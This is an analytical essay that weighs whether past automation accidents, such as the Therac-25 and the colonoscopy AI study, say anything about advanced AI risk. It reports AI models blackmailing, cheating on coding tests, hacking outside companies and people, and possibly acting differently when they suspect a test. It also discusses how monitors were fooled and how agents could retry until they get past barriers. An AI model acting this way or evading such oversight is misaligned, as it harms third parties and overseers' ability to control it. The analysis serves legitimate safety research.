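The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The detection rate for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall, though there were few of them.

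Other explanations are harder to exclude, because the study had no comparison centres without AI over the same months. The trial randomised which days had AI, but it could not randomise whether patients were examined before or after AI was introduced. The later patients were younger, which would lower the detection rate, and included more men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower once AI had been introduced. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the two groups may have differed in ways that could not be adjusted for.

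Workload also changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including AI-assisted ones, and that busier doctors might miss more. The true increase was probably larger, since the second figure omits those first 100 examinations at each centre.

The researchers said in The Hospitalist that they were surprised the drop was bigger at centres with initially higher detection rates. That pattern may be partly luck, since a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to look worse in the next three whatever happens. This could explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others, but not why the average fell.

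Even if the AI did cause the decline, it isn't clear that Bainbridge's mechanism was at work. The 19 doctors had been in practice for almost 28 years on average, and their unaided examinations fell only from about 42 each in the first period to 34 in the second, so they lost little practice. A change in how they searched the bowel lining seems more likely. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who get reliable prompts shift their attention to other parts of the job, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the unaided skill. Another letter on the same pages cites research in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel lining when AI was helping them. If that habit persists on days without AI, detection would fall even though the doctors still knew how to do a colonoscopy.

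The difference affects which remedy is appropriate, because extra practice would help with faded skill, while a doctor who has stopped searching the whole screen might only need a reminder. Someone who reasons from pilots to doctors can therefore predict the outcome correctly but choose the wrong remedy.

In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real. They also noted that if exposure to AI makes doctors worse without it, the unaided groups in existing trials of AI in colonoscopy may have done worse than they otherwise would have. Those trials, which show AI raising detection by about 8 percentage points on average, would then exaggerate the benefit.

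Even an ambiguous study of the target can change the risk estimate more than a large number of old cases. Suppose a decline like this would appear in 60% of such studies if AI does weaken unaided performance, and in 20% if it does not, because of workload and other causes. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and t rises from 20% to 43%. With m at 0.99, the risk in the transfer model rises from 7.5% to almost 14%. The 60% and 20% are guesses, and the ratio would be close to 1 for a reader who thinks workload explains nearly all of the decline.

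### Whether a long list of precedents adds support

Old cases can raise t if they are varied enough. Suppose there is a 1 in 9 chance that a mechanism operates in every kind of system that people supervise, and that otherwise it operates in only one kind in ten. If AI is just another kind, then t, the chance that the mechanism operates there, is 20%. Suppose a researcher then picks a new kind of system without knowing whether it has the mechanism, and finds that it does. That result is ten times as probable if the mechanism is universal, so t rises to 60%. A second such finding raises it to 93%. With m at 1, the risk rises from 7.6% to 19% and then 28%, well past the earlier ceiling. More accidents in a kind of system already known to have the mechanism would have left t at 20%.

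This works only if the researcher would also have reported a failure to find the mechanism. Someone who searches 100 kinds of system and presents three that fit has shown almost nothing, since a mechanism that operates in one kind in ten would almost certainly be found in at least three. The argument also assumes that AI is no stranger than the systems tested. If the mechanism depends on something that all the older systems share and AI lacks, testing a variety of older systems will not reveal that dependence.

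People who warn about superintelligence sometimes collect precedents from many fields to make a dozen or more of its possible failures seem like familiar events. The list might include Cortés's defeat of the Aztecs, Pizarro's defeat of the Incas, the East India Company's rise from trader to ruler, the spread of rabbits across Australia, the growth of tumours, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Few of these are automation accidents, and Stuxnet was sabotage.

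In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. A tumour and a trading company can therefore be analogous even though they look nothing like each other. But loose relations are easy to find. "Something small takes over something large" describes Pizarro in Peru, a hit song or a supermarket chain. Cases count as repeated evidence for one mechanism only if they work in the same way, and a tumour that diverts the body's blood supply works differently from an army that captures an emperor.

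The cases were also chosen for how they ended, so they can't be used to estimate how often an advantage turns into control. They include Cortés and the rabbits but omit similar cases that ended differently. Pánfilo de Narváez, a contemporary of Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with comparable weapons and ambitions, and four of them survived. Most species that people carry to new places never become pests.

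The conquests establish that a small group with better weapons and organisation can overpower a much larger society. A couple of cases are enough to establish this, and further examples add little. All of them involve people who had set out to conquer, so adding more does not help to answer whether a trained AI system would want anything similar.

### Parables in place of evidence

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to arguing from stories. They complain that nearly every chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book opens with an allegory or is itself a story. The chapter with the main argument for misalignment has about 800 words of dialogue between aliens and more than 1,400 about a fictional AI company, and by their account it cites effectively no empirical research. They conclude that the book's theory is untestable because it makes predictions only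 about systems that don't exist yet.

Some of their criticisms are the kind that Bartha's conditions call for. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which shaped humans in ways that nobody could have predicted from the goal of reproduction. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution acts on a genome, which contains none of what a person learns in a lifetime, while training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. If human desires are unpredictable because evolution shaped them indirectly, that unpredictability should not carry over to AI. This is the right way to attack an analogy, because it addresses the mechanism. They are also right to dismiss the book's comparison with young dragons that grow up and roast their owners, since there are no facts about dragons to carry over to AI.

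They are less strict with their own examples. They argue that people could make genetically enhanced humans safe by watching for problems over many generations, although no such humans exist either. They also expect AI to become safe through trial and correction because cars and planes did, which is an argument by analogy.

Hatz (2025) offers reasonable grounds for using analogies as aids to thought, but these don't settle whether analogies are evidence, which is what Barnett and colleagues were asking. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, Hatz finds that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ a lot. It can give people concepts for discussing strategy, help them avoid policies that failed, or make ambitious proposals thinkable. People can also learn from discovering that a successful nuclear policy would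 not work for AI.

A commenter on the essay gives a better reply, which is that some dangers may appear only in more capable systems, where observing them directly would come too late. The commenter adds that a sound chain of reasoning about a future system is still a reason for concern. An analogy can contribute a link to that chain if it identifies a mechanism whose parts people can look for in AI now. Bainbridge's did, so doctors could check for it. An allegory about aliens can explain what an author means, but it does not change m or t.

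Yudkowsky and Soares use evidence from AI systems as well as stories. As Barnett and colleagues acknowledge, the book's online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour in these systems, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Barnett and colleagues read these as human failings, not signs of alien motives. This disagreement is about AI itself, the target of the analogy, so evidence about AI systems can still change someone's mind.

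The same goes for their optimism. Their best support for trial and correction comes from AI. By their account, OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This is evidence that the method transfers from cars and planes to language models, but only to models that could not have stopped OpenAI from fixing them.

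## What changes when the system is general-purpose

Cars and planes each do one kind of job, as the Therac-25 did. A language model can draft a contract, translate a letter and write code for a chemical plant. *Generality* is the range of tasks and settings in which one system can act without being redesigned, and it comes in degrees. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes the history of computing as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do something new. Machine learning was one such rung, because programmers could collect examples instead of working out the logic of every task.

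The machines behind the classic accidents stood low on that ladder:

| | Therac-25 | General-purpose AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Deliver a beam of electrons or X-rays | Whatever a user asks for |
| Specification | Engineers could write down the correct setting for every treatment | Nobody can write down the correct response to every request |
| Operating range | Known energies, doses and turntable positions | Any subject, any length, any software it can reach |
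| Natural unit of exposure | One irradiation | None that suits every use |

People who think these differences weaken the evidence from old accidents usually rely on four premises: the task no longer limits how the system can fail, exposure is hard to count, many copies share one flaw, and each new version may behave differently from the last. These premises do not all shift the estimate of risk in the same direction.

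### Failures that the task does not limit

Because of its function, a Therac-25 could at worst injure the person on its table. AECL's analysts could in principle have listed every dangerous combination of beam and turntable settings, but the developer of a general-purpose system cannot make such a list. Narayanan and Kapoor give two mild examples. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures.

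Testing can miss most of the rare ways people use a general-purpose system. Suppose a system has 1,000 unusual kinds of use, each making up one request in 100,000. A developer who tests 20,000 requests chosen at random will miss about 820 of those kinds. If the system then handles a billion requests, about 8 million will be of a kind that the developer never tested.

Old accidents therefore understate how many different ways a general system can fail, and probably how bad the worst failure could be. But a system can only damage what it has access to, so an agent that can read one database and write to nothing can cause few kinds of accident, however many subjects it can discuss. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system only the access its job requires, a security principle called "least privilege". The Therac-25 accidents are still a fairly good guide to how an agent restricted in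 this way could fail.

Narrow systems can also fail outside the range their developers had in mind, because complexity can be enough to cause such a failure. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool that only predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but then missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tests gave the tool part of the answer.

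### No agreed unit of exposure

An accident rate needs a denominator, and for a general-purpose system it is unclear what to count. A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Exposure therefore looks much larger when measured by users than by hours.

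Counting tasks doesn't solve the problem, because the tasks get longer. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that models completed fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and later more than 40%. If one version of an agent does ten-minute jobs, a later version does eight-hour jobs, and each causes one serious accident per 100,000 jobs, then the two are equally safe per job, but the later version is 48 times safer per hour of work. Yet a mistake early in an eight-hour job has far longer to do damage before anyone checks the work.

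Choosing a unit for accident rates is less of a problem for airlines than for general-purpose AI, because every flight, long or short, has one take-off and one landing. Airlines can report accidents both per flight and per hour and let readers choose. For AI, the choice of unit can change whether the accident rate appears to be rising or falling. This difficulty makes historical accident rates less informative about AI risk, but it doesn't make them too high or too low.

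### One flaw in many copies

Every copy of a model has the same flaws. Suppose 1,000 chemical plants each run a different control system, and each system has a 1% chance per year of failing dangerously. Together the plants will average ten failures a year, and a year with more than 20 will come less than once in 500 years. Now suppose all 1,000 run the same system, and there is a 1% chance per year that some unusual condition makes every copy fail at once. The average is still ten failures a year, but they come 1,000 at a time, about once a century.

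Shared flaws also make a clean record look better than it is. The plants with the common system have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a failure. Their owners could then cite 10,000 plant-years of safe operation, and the rule of thumb from the Therac-25 example would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.03% per plant-year, even though the true rate is 1%. The rule fails because the plants are not independent. The owners have in effect watched one system for ten years, which is far too short to rule out an annual risk of 1%.

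Old automation accidents mostly happened to one machine at a time. If many copies of a general-purpose AI system can fail at once, those accidents understate how large an AI accident could be, though not necessarily the average harm. The difference is one of degree, because older machines also shared faults. All eleven Therac-25 machines ran essentially the same program, and airlines all over the world flew Airbuses whose speed probes could ice up. These faults hurt people in one place at a time because each needed a rare local trigger, such as a quick correction at the keyboard or a particular storm.

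Having many copies of a system helps reveal flaws that appear rarely and at random. A small hospital might take a lifetime to find a flaw that appears once in a million uses, but a service with 100 million uses a day would encounter it about 100 times on the first day. The flaws to worry about are those that stay hidden until every copy meets the same condition, such as a date, a change in another program they all rely on, or an input that spreads from one copy to the next.

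Narayanan and Kapoor accept that shared flaws are a danger, and compare a world that relies on a few AI models with the 2000s, when computer worms spread across the many machines running Microsoft Windows. The worms were attacks, so they illustrate how harm spreads but can't be used to estimate an accident rate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend having more models from more developers. This would reduce the damage from any single flaw, but by less if the developers train their models in similar ways on similar data, because the models may then share flaws.

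### Records that belong to an earlier version

The Therac-20's clean record was weak evidence that the Therac-25 was safe, although the two shared code. AI developers replace their models far more often than AECL replaced its machines. In November 2026, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

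So the problem of transfer arises within a single company's products. If each release has a 20% chance of changing the behaviour in question, the chance that it is still the same after six releases is only 26%. The change may be for the better. OpenAI's models, for example, became easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Old records are therefore weaker evidence about a new version, and nobody can tell from the records alone whether they make it look too dangerous or too safe.

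Anthropic's assessments of its own models are a current example. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company judged the risk that its summer 2025 models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the same judgment would cover future models within a specified scope. By August 2026 the company had newer models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the company's second regular Risk Report, which covers February to July 2026, notes that the rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low", even though more months had passed without a catastrophe.

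Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. But it also lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, which will not last, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts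 of it, but cut nothing.

If a model has done no serious damage because it couldn't, its clean record is almost no evidence about what it would do if it could. Suppose a model with bad tendencies gets 1,000 opportunities to do serious damage and tries every time. If each try has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the model has a 99% chance of ending up with a clean record. A model with good tendencies is certain to have one, so the likelihood ratio in favour of good tendencies is only 1.01. If each try had a 1 in 100 chance of success, the same record would favour good tendencies by about 23,000 to 1. These figures assume that failed attempts go unnoticed and that the model does not wait for a better moment. Whether it would wait depends on its goals.

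The eventual ratio sounds reassuring, but developers can only collect that evidence by running a model that is able to do the damage.

METR has also tested the safeguards more directly. In a progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard, because monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. That inference is reasonable for current models, which presumably have to do much of their planning in writing, but it would not cover a model that could plan the same thing without writing it down.

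A similar pattern appears for the risk that AI will speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to manage it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A year earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) likewise called most language models at the time "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about later ones. These judgments are compatible if the good behaviour of weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones.

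### Errors that a general system could catch

Generality can also prevent accidents. At Tyler, the Therac-25's program could not analyze why the dose reading was so low. A general system might have taken into account that a saturated sensor can read low and that the operator had just changed an X to an E, and blocked the beam until someone had looked at the patient. To the extent that AI systems can do this reliably, estimates of their risk based on accidents with fixed programs are too high.

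Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to build on such abilities, with models that check the safety of other models' proposed actions or pass a decision to a human when they are unsure. A checker helps less the more flaws it shares with the model it checks. A checker that catches 90% of errors cuts accidents to a tenth. But if neither model can recognise a fifth of the errors, the checker catches 90% of the remaining four fifths, which is 72% of the total, and accidents fall only to 28% of their former number. If the checker is a copy of the model it checks, the two will probably share many flaws.

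A company that runs its model on its own servers can also replace it for every user in an afternoon. The Therac-25, by contrast, went on injuring people for a year and a half after the first overdose, and airlines had to replace icing-prone probes one aircraft at a time. People who reason from old accidents will therefore tend to overestimate how long a *known* fault will go on doing harm.

Three things limit this advantage. First, someone has to notice the fault. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs). Second, the company has to control the copies, and it loses that control once it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). Third, a bad update arrives as quickly as a good one, as xAI found when a change to Grok's filters led the chatbot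 to praise Hitler.

A learned fault is also harder to correct. AECL fixed the counter overflow by changing how one variable was set. A developer usually has to retrain a model, then check that the fault is gone and not just harder to see in tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that when a company reports good scores on alignment tests, outsiders find it hard to tell whether the model learned in training to game the tests.

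### First attempts and gradual learning

The most important disagreement about history concerns what happens after something goes badly wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people will have to align a superintelligence without the repeated trial and error that made other technologies safe, because a failure would leave no one alive to learn from it. They compare the task with three fields of engineering. Space probes are out of reach once launched, so a fault missed on the ground may be permanent. Nuclear reactors can run away faster than operators can respond, and the margin between useful power and disaster is narrow. Computer security is hard because a program that works for millions of ordinary users may still fail on one strange input, and an intelligent opponent will search for it. They think superintelligence would combine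 all these difficulties.

They do not claim that any of these cases is a close match. A page on the book's website titled *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* begins with "Yes". It says AI could be easier than nuclear engineering in one way, because people who fully understood AI could choose how their system thinks, while nobody can choose the physics of a reactor, but it adds that nobody is anywhere near such an understanding. It also lists ten ways in which nuclear weapons are easier to manage. For example, making one bomb in a laboratory does not let anyone deploy 100,000 copies a week later, and engineers can calculate a bomb's approximate power before they build it. The page concludes that analogies to superintelligence "only apply in narrow ways".

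This concession is to their credit, but it limits how far the probes and reactors can support their argument. The history of spaceflight supports the claim that even competent teams will sometimes lose a new and complicated machine if nobody can repair it after it starts. Determining whether superintelligence meets that condition requires evidence about AI. NASA could not repair the Mars Observer, but it did send another probe. The comparison supports a prediction of extinction only if the first serious AI failure would leave no chance to try again, and no space probe can show that. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay on the Mars Observer repeats the argument without softening it.

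Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep getting second attempts, because a company will not hand an important decision to a system that has not proved itself on less important ones. They imagine a robot that someone sends to the shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. Self-driving cars have followed roughly this path. Software learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because each expansion onto real roads had to be safe enough to allow the next.

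They also use history to answer the worry that companies will compete recklessly. Steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation all had periods when companies competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made the companies bear the cost. They observe that among self-driving car firms, the cautious Waymo has prospered, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. They believe that safety caused much of this difference. They may be right, but their sample is only three firms, and they leave open the outcome for a fourth, Tesla.

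Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from failures that were local, visible and easy to blame on someone. They acknowledge that social media was different, because researchers still dispute what harm the recommendation algorithms did and regulators were slow to act. They also grant that a company might become so dominant that its failure "might take down civilization with it", though they regard such concentration as the bigger problem. They do not offer their view as a forecast for all time, and they say they do not know what comes after the fairly advanced AI they describe. Later in 2025 they went further in a joint article with the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, which accepted that AI matching people at practically everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

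The two sides differ little on the history of nuclear power. Narayanan and Kapoor call it the right comparison for AI accidents, because the harm falls near the plant and local people turn against the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the rest of the world can learn from a reactor explosion, but they argue that a superintelligence would leave no one alive to learn.

### Whether the first severe failures can teach anyone

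The dispute therefore depends on whether people will survive the first severe failures of advanced AI and learn from them. If people survive a failure but misunderstand it, the danger remains.

What matters most is whether people learn faster than the systems become more dangerous. Suppose the first severe failure has a 2% chance of being one that humanity does not survive. The chance of getting through five such failures depends heavily on what happens to that 2%:

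| Danger of each severe failure compared with the one before | Chance of surviving all five |
|---|---|
| Half as great, because people learned the right lesson | 96% |
| The same | 90% |
| Twice as great, because capabilities outran the lessons | 49% |

Aviation belongs in the top row. Aircraft grew larger and faster, but a crash in 1990 could no more stop the industry from learning than a crash in 1930 could, and investigators had years between one generation of aircraft and the next. Yudkowsky and Soares would put AI below the bottom row, because they think the chance of disaster jumps to near certainty once a system is powerful enough. Neither the invented 2% nor another case from before AI affects which row is right for AI.

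In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and surprised OpenAI's officials, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Cotra writes that after a series of such incidents, Anthropic also reported slowing part of its training to improve safety.

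In one respect, the incident went as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. The failure was survivable and public, and within weeks OpenAI had changed how it worked, roughly as the owners of the paperclip robot would have done. But the incident also counts against their premise that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and much less while companies develop it. That premise is why they expect slow adoption to provide protection. OpenAI had not deployed this agent, and a system that can reach other companies' computers during a test puts those companies at risk before any customer has decided whether to trust it.

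People also disagree about what lesson to draw from an incident. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms of the company, including one about a letter to Congress on incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. AECL's engineers had similarly settled on a faulty microswitch as the cause of the overdose in Hamilton, and the software continued to put patients at risk. A misconfiguration may have been the main cause in Anthropic's case, but a company that stops investigating at the first cause it can fix will not find out.

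Benton (2026) says in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided anything as severe partly through luck. If luck played a part, comparing the two companies' records would reveal little about whose safety methods were better.

The attack does little to help us choose between the two views of advanced AI, because both predict survivable failures from systems that are not yet very powerful. The next few generations of models will be a better test. If OpenAI's repairs still work on much more capable agents, that will be evidence of the kind of learning that made flying safe. But aviation will look like the wrong precedent if each generation breaks out in a new way that the last repairs did not cover, even if every failure so far has been survivable.

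## What changes when the system pursues goals

After airlines replaced the type of speed probe that had iced up on Air France 447, their aircraft did not adapt to get around the change. An AI agent that meets a new barrier may well look for another way to finish its task, since developers train agents to get past obstacles. *Agency* is the degree to which a system chooses actions for their effect on a goal and adapts when something obstructs it. A goal here is an outcome that the system tends to bring about from many different starting points. A system can have a goal in this sense without having feelings or knowing what it is doing.

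### From thermostats to planners

One way to compare the agency of different machines is to block their usual route to a goal and watch what they do next. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is too cold. If someone opens a window, the heating stays on longer, which is a small adaptation. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat until somebody repairs the boiler.

An autopilot has more agency. It holds an aircraft's altitude and heading through unpredictable gusts by selecting among many small movements of the controls. But it adapts only in ways its engineers built in. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected when the airspeed readings became inconsistent.

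A system that plans has more agency still, because it compares the likely results of several actions before taking one. A satellite navigation device compares routes this way. An agent built on a language model can compare any actions it is able to take on a computer, including ones that no engineer thought to list, and it can write another command if one fails.

A system can have much agency and little generality, or the reverse. A chess program plans many moves ahead but can only play chess, while a translation program handles text on any subject but plans very little. The Therac-25 had little of either. Its program followed a fixed sequence, and when a check failed it stopped and waited for the operator.

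Agency is a common and strong reason to doubt that old accidents tell us much about advanced AI. A valve does not respond to safeguards. If engineers install a second valve behind it, the first does not become more likely to stick, either in general or when the second is out of service. But a goal-directed system, even one that is not hostile, may go around a safeguard that is in its way if that is the best remaining way to reach the goal.

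OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident describes the actions of the company's models as unintended and a byproduct of attempts to solve security tests. One of its lessons is that security controls must be independent of one another.

### Three barriers and one cause

Suppose three barriers can stop an AI agent from making a harmful payment: limits on what the agent can access, a second program that watches its actions, and an employee who approves transfers. Each barrier fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the barriers fail independently, all three fail together once in 100 × 100 × 100 times, or once in a million.

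That figure depends almost entirely on the word "independently". Suppose instead that some of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats all three at once:

| Share of each barrier's failures due to the common cause | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| None | One in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About one in 10,000 |
| 10% | About one in 1,000 |
| All | One in 100 |

Even if only 1% of failures have a common cause, the three barriers are about 100 times more likely to fail together. With an AI agent, the common cause might be a false but convincing explanation of what a payment is for, which could get past both the monitoring program and the employee. If the monitoring program is a copy of the agent, their shared flaws are another common cause.

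In older accidents too, a single cause could defeat several safeguards. The program that ran the Therac-25 also did most of the safety checks, so one programming error could both create a dangerous setting and let it through. Airliners carry several speed probes in case one fails, but ice can block more than one at once, as it did on the TAM flight of 2003. The agency objection is therefore a matter of degree here. Decades before AI agents existed, multiplying the failure rates of supposedly independent safeguards was already likely to underestimate the risk.

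The bigger difference is that an agent can try again. Suppose it has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past each of three barriers on each attempt. If it has to get past all three in a single attempt, it will need a million attempts on average. If it can get past the first, keep that position and start on the second, it will need only 300. A similar fourth barrier would raise that average to 400.

Detecting failed attempts helps much more. If the company detects one failed attempt in ten and shuts the agent down when it does, the agent's chance of getting past all three barriers falls to about one in 1,300. A barrier that the agent cannot affect also keeps its value. The hardware monitor at Yakima cut off any excessive beam regardless of what the software did, and a similar limit would stop a harmful command whether it came from a bug or from the agent's plan.

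Sabotage may be a more useful precedent than accidents for a system that works around its safeguards. At Maroochy, Vitek Boden kept sending commands while engineers searched the equipment for faults. He is a better model of a persistent opponent than a faulty component is, though his case can't tell us how often AI agents would act this way.

### What a clean test record is worth

Good behaviour is also weaker evidence of safety when a system pursues goals. A model that could not do serious damage will have a clean record whatever its tendencies. So will a model that could do such damage but would behave well whenever it classified the situation as a test.

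In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Engineers added this behaviour on purpose, so it was fraud rather than an accident. An AI model might learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-release tests of models. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

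The 96% figure does not show that the model concluded it was in a test, changed its behaviour as a result, or would behave badly anywhere else. An honest bank clerk may wonder whether a customer is an inspector and still serve them as usual. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary work. If the model has the same suspicion in 90% of real jobs, the likelihood ratio is 1.07 and the suspicion hardly separates tests from real use. At 5%, the ratio is 19, and a model that acted on the suspicion would be right most of the time.

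What the finding does show is that testers can no longer assume the model took their scenario for real. An invented example gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a model with bad tendencies does something harmful in 5% of the runs it takes for real and in none of those it takes for a test, while a model with good tendencies never does anything harmful. Each goes through 100 test runs:

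| Share of tests the bad model takes for tests | Its chance of a clean record | Likelihood ratio in favour of good tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 169 |
| Half | 8% | 13 |
| 96% | 82% | 1.2 |
| All | 100% | 1 |

The third row is a worst case for the AISI result, calculated as if every suspicion were a firm belief. Testers would then need about 2,600 runs to get as much evidence as 100 runs would give if the model never suspected a test. In the last row, no number of runs would help.

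Another measure comes closer to showing that suspicion affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% could include both choices to double-check a file and choices to hide a theft.

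The direction is not obvious, because a model may behave worse when it thinks nothing is real. AISI saw this in its own security tests in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the scenario as a simulation. That seems right, since the model had already made this mistake about real people.

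Bad behaviour in a test can be stronger evidence than good behaviour, because a well-behaved model has little reason to attack anyone, while a badly behaved one may also leave people alone.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. More clean runs of the same kind would not settle the question. Testers would need to compare runs the model believes are real with runs it believes are tests, much as the Volkswagen case depended on how the cars performed on ordinary roads.

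The timing of tests also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the earlier testing itself, but its point about timing is sound.

### Whether AI failures resemble accidents

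So far the argument has assumed that when an AI system fails, it is steadily pursuing something. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure how often that is true. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the part of a model's error that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and *variance* is the part that changes from one run to the next. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

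Suppose an AI system should set a reactor to 70 degrees, and engineers run it four times from the same starting point:

| Settings in four runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74, 74, 74, 74 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 66, 74, 66, 74 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 72, 76, 72, 76 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |

The first system behaves as if its target were 74, a pattern Hägele and colleagues link to misalignment. The second is right on average but keeps missing its target, which they link to industrial accidents.

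The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula based on probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

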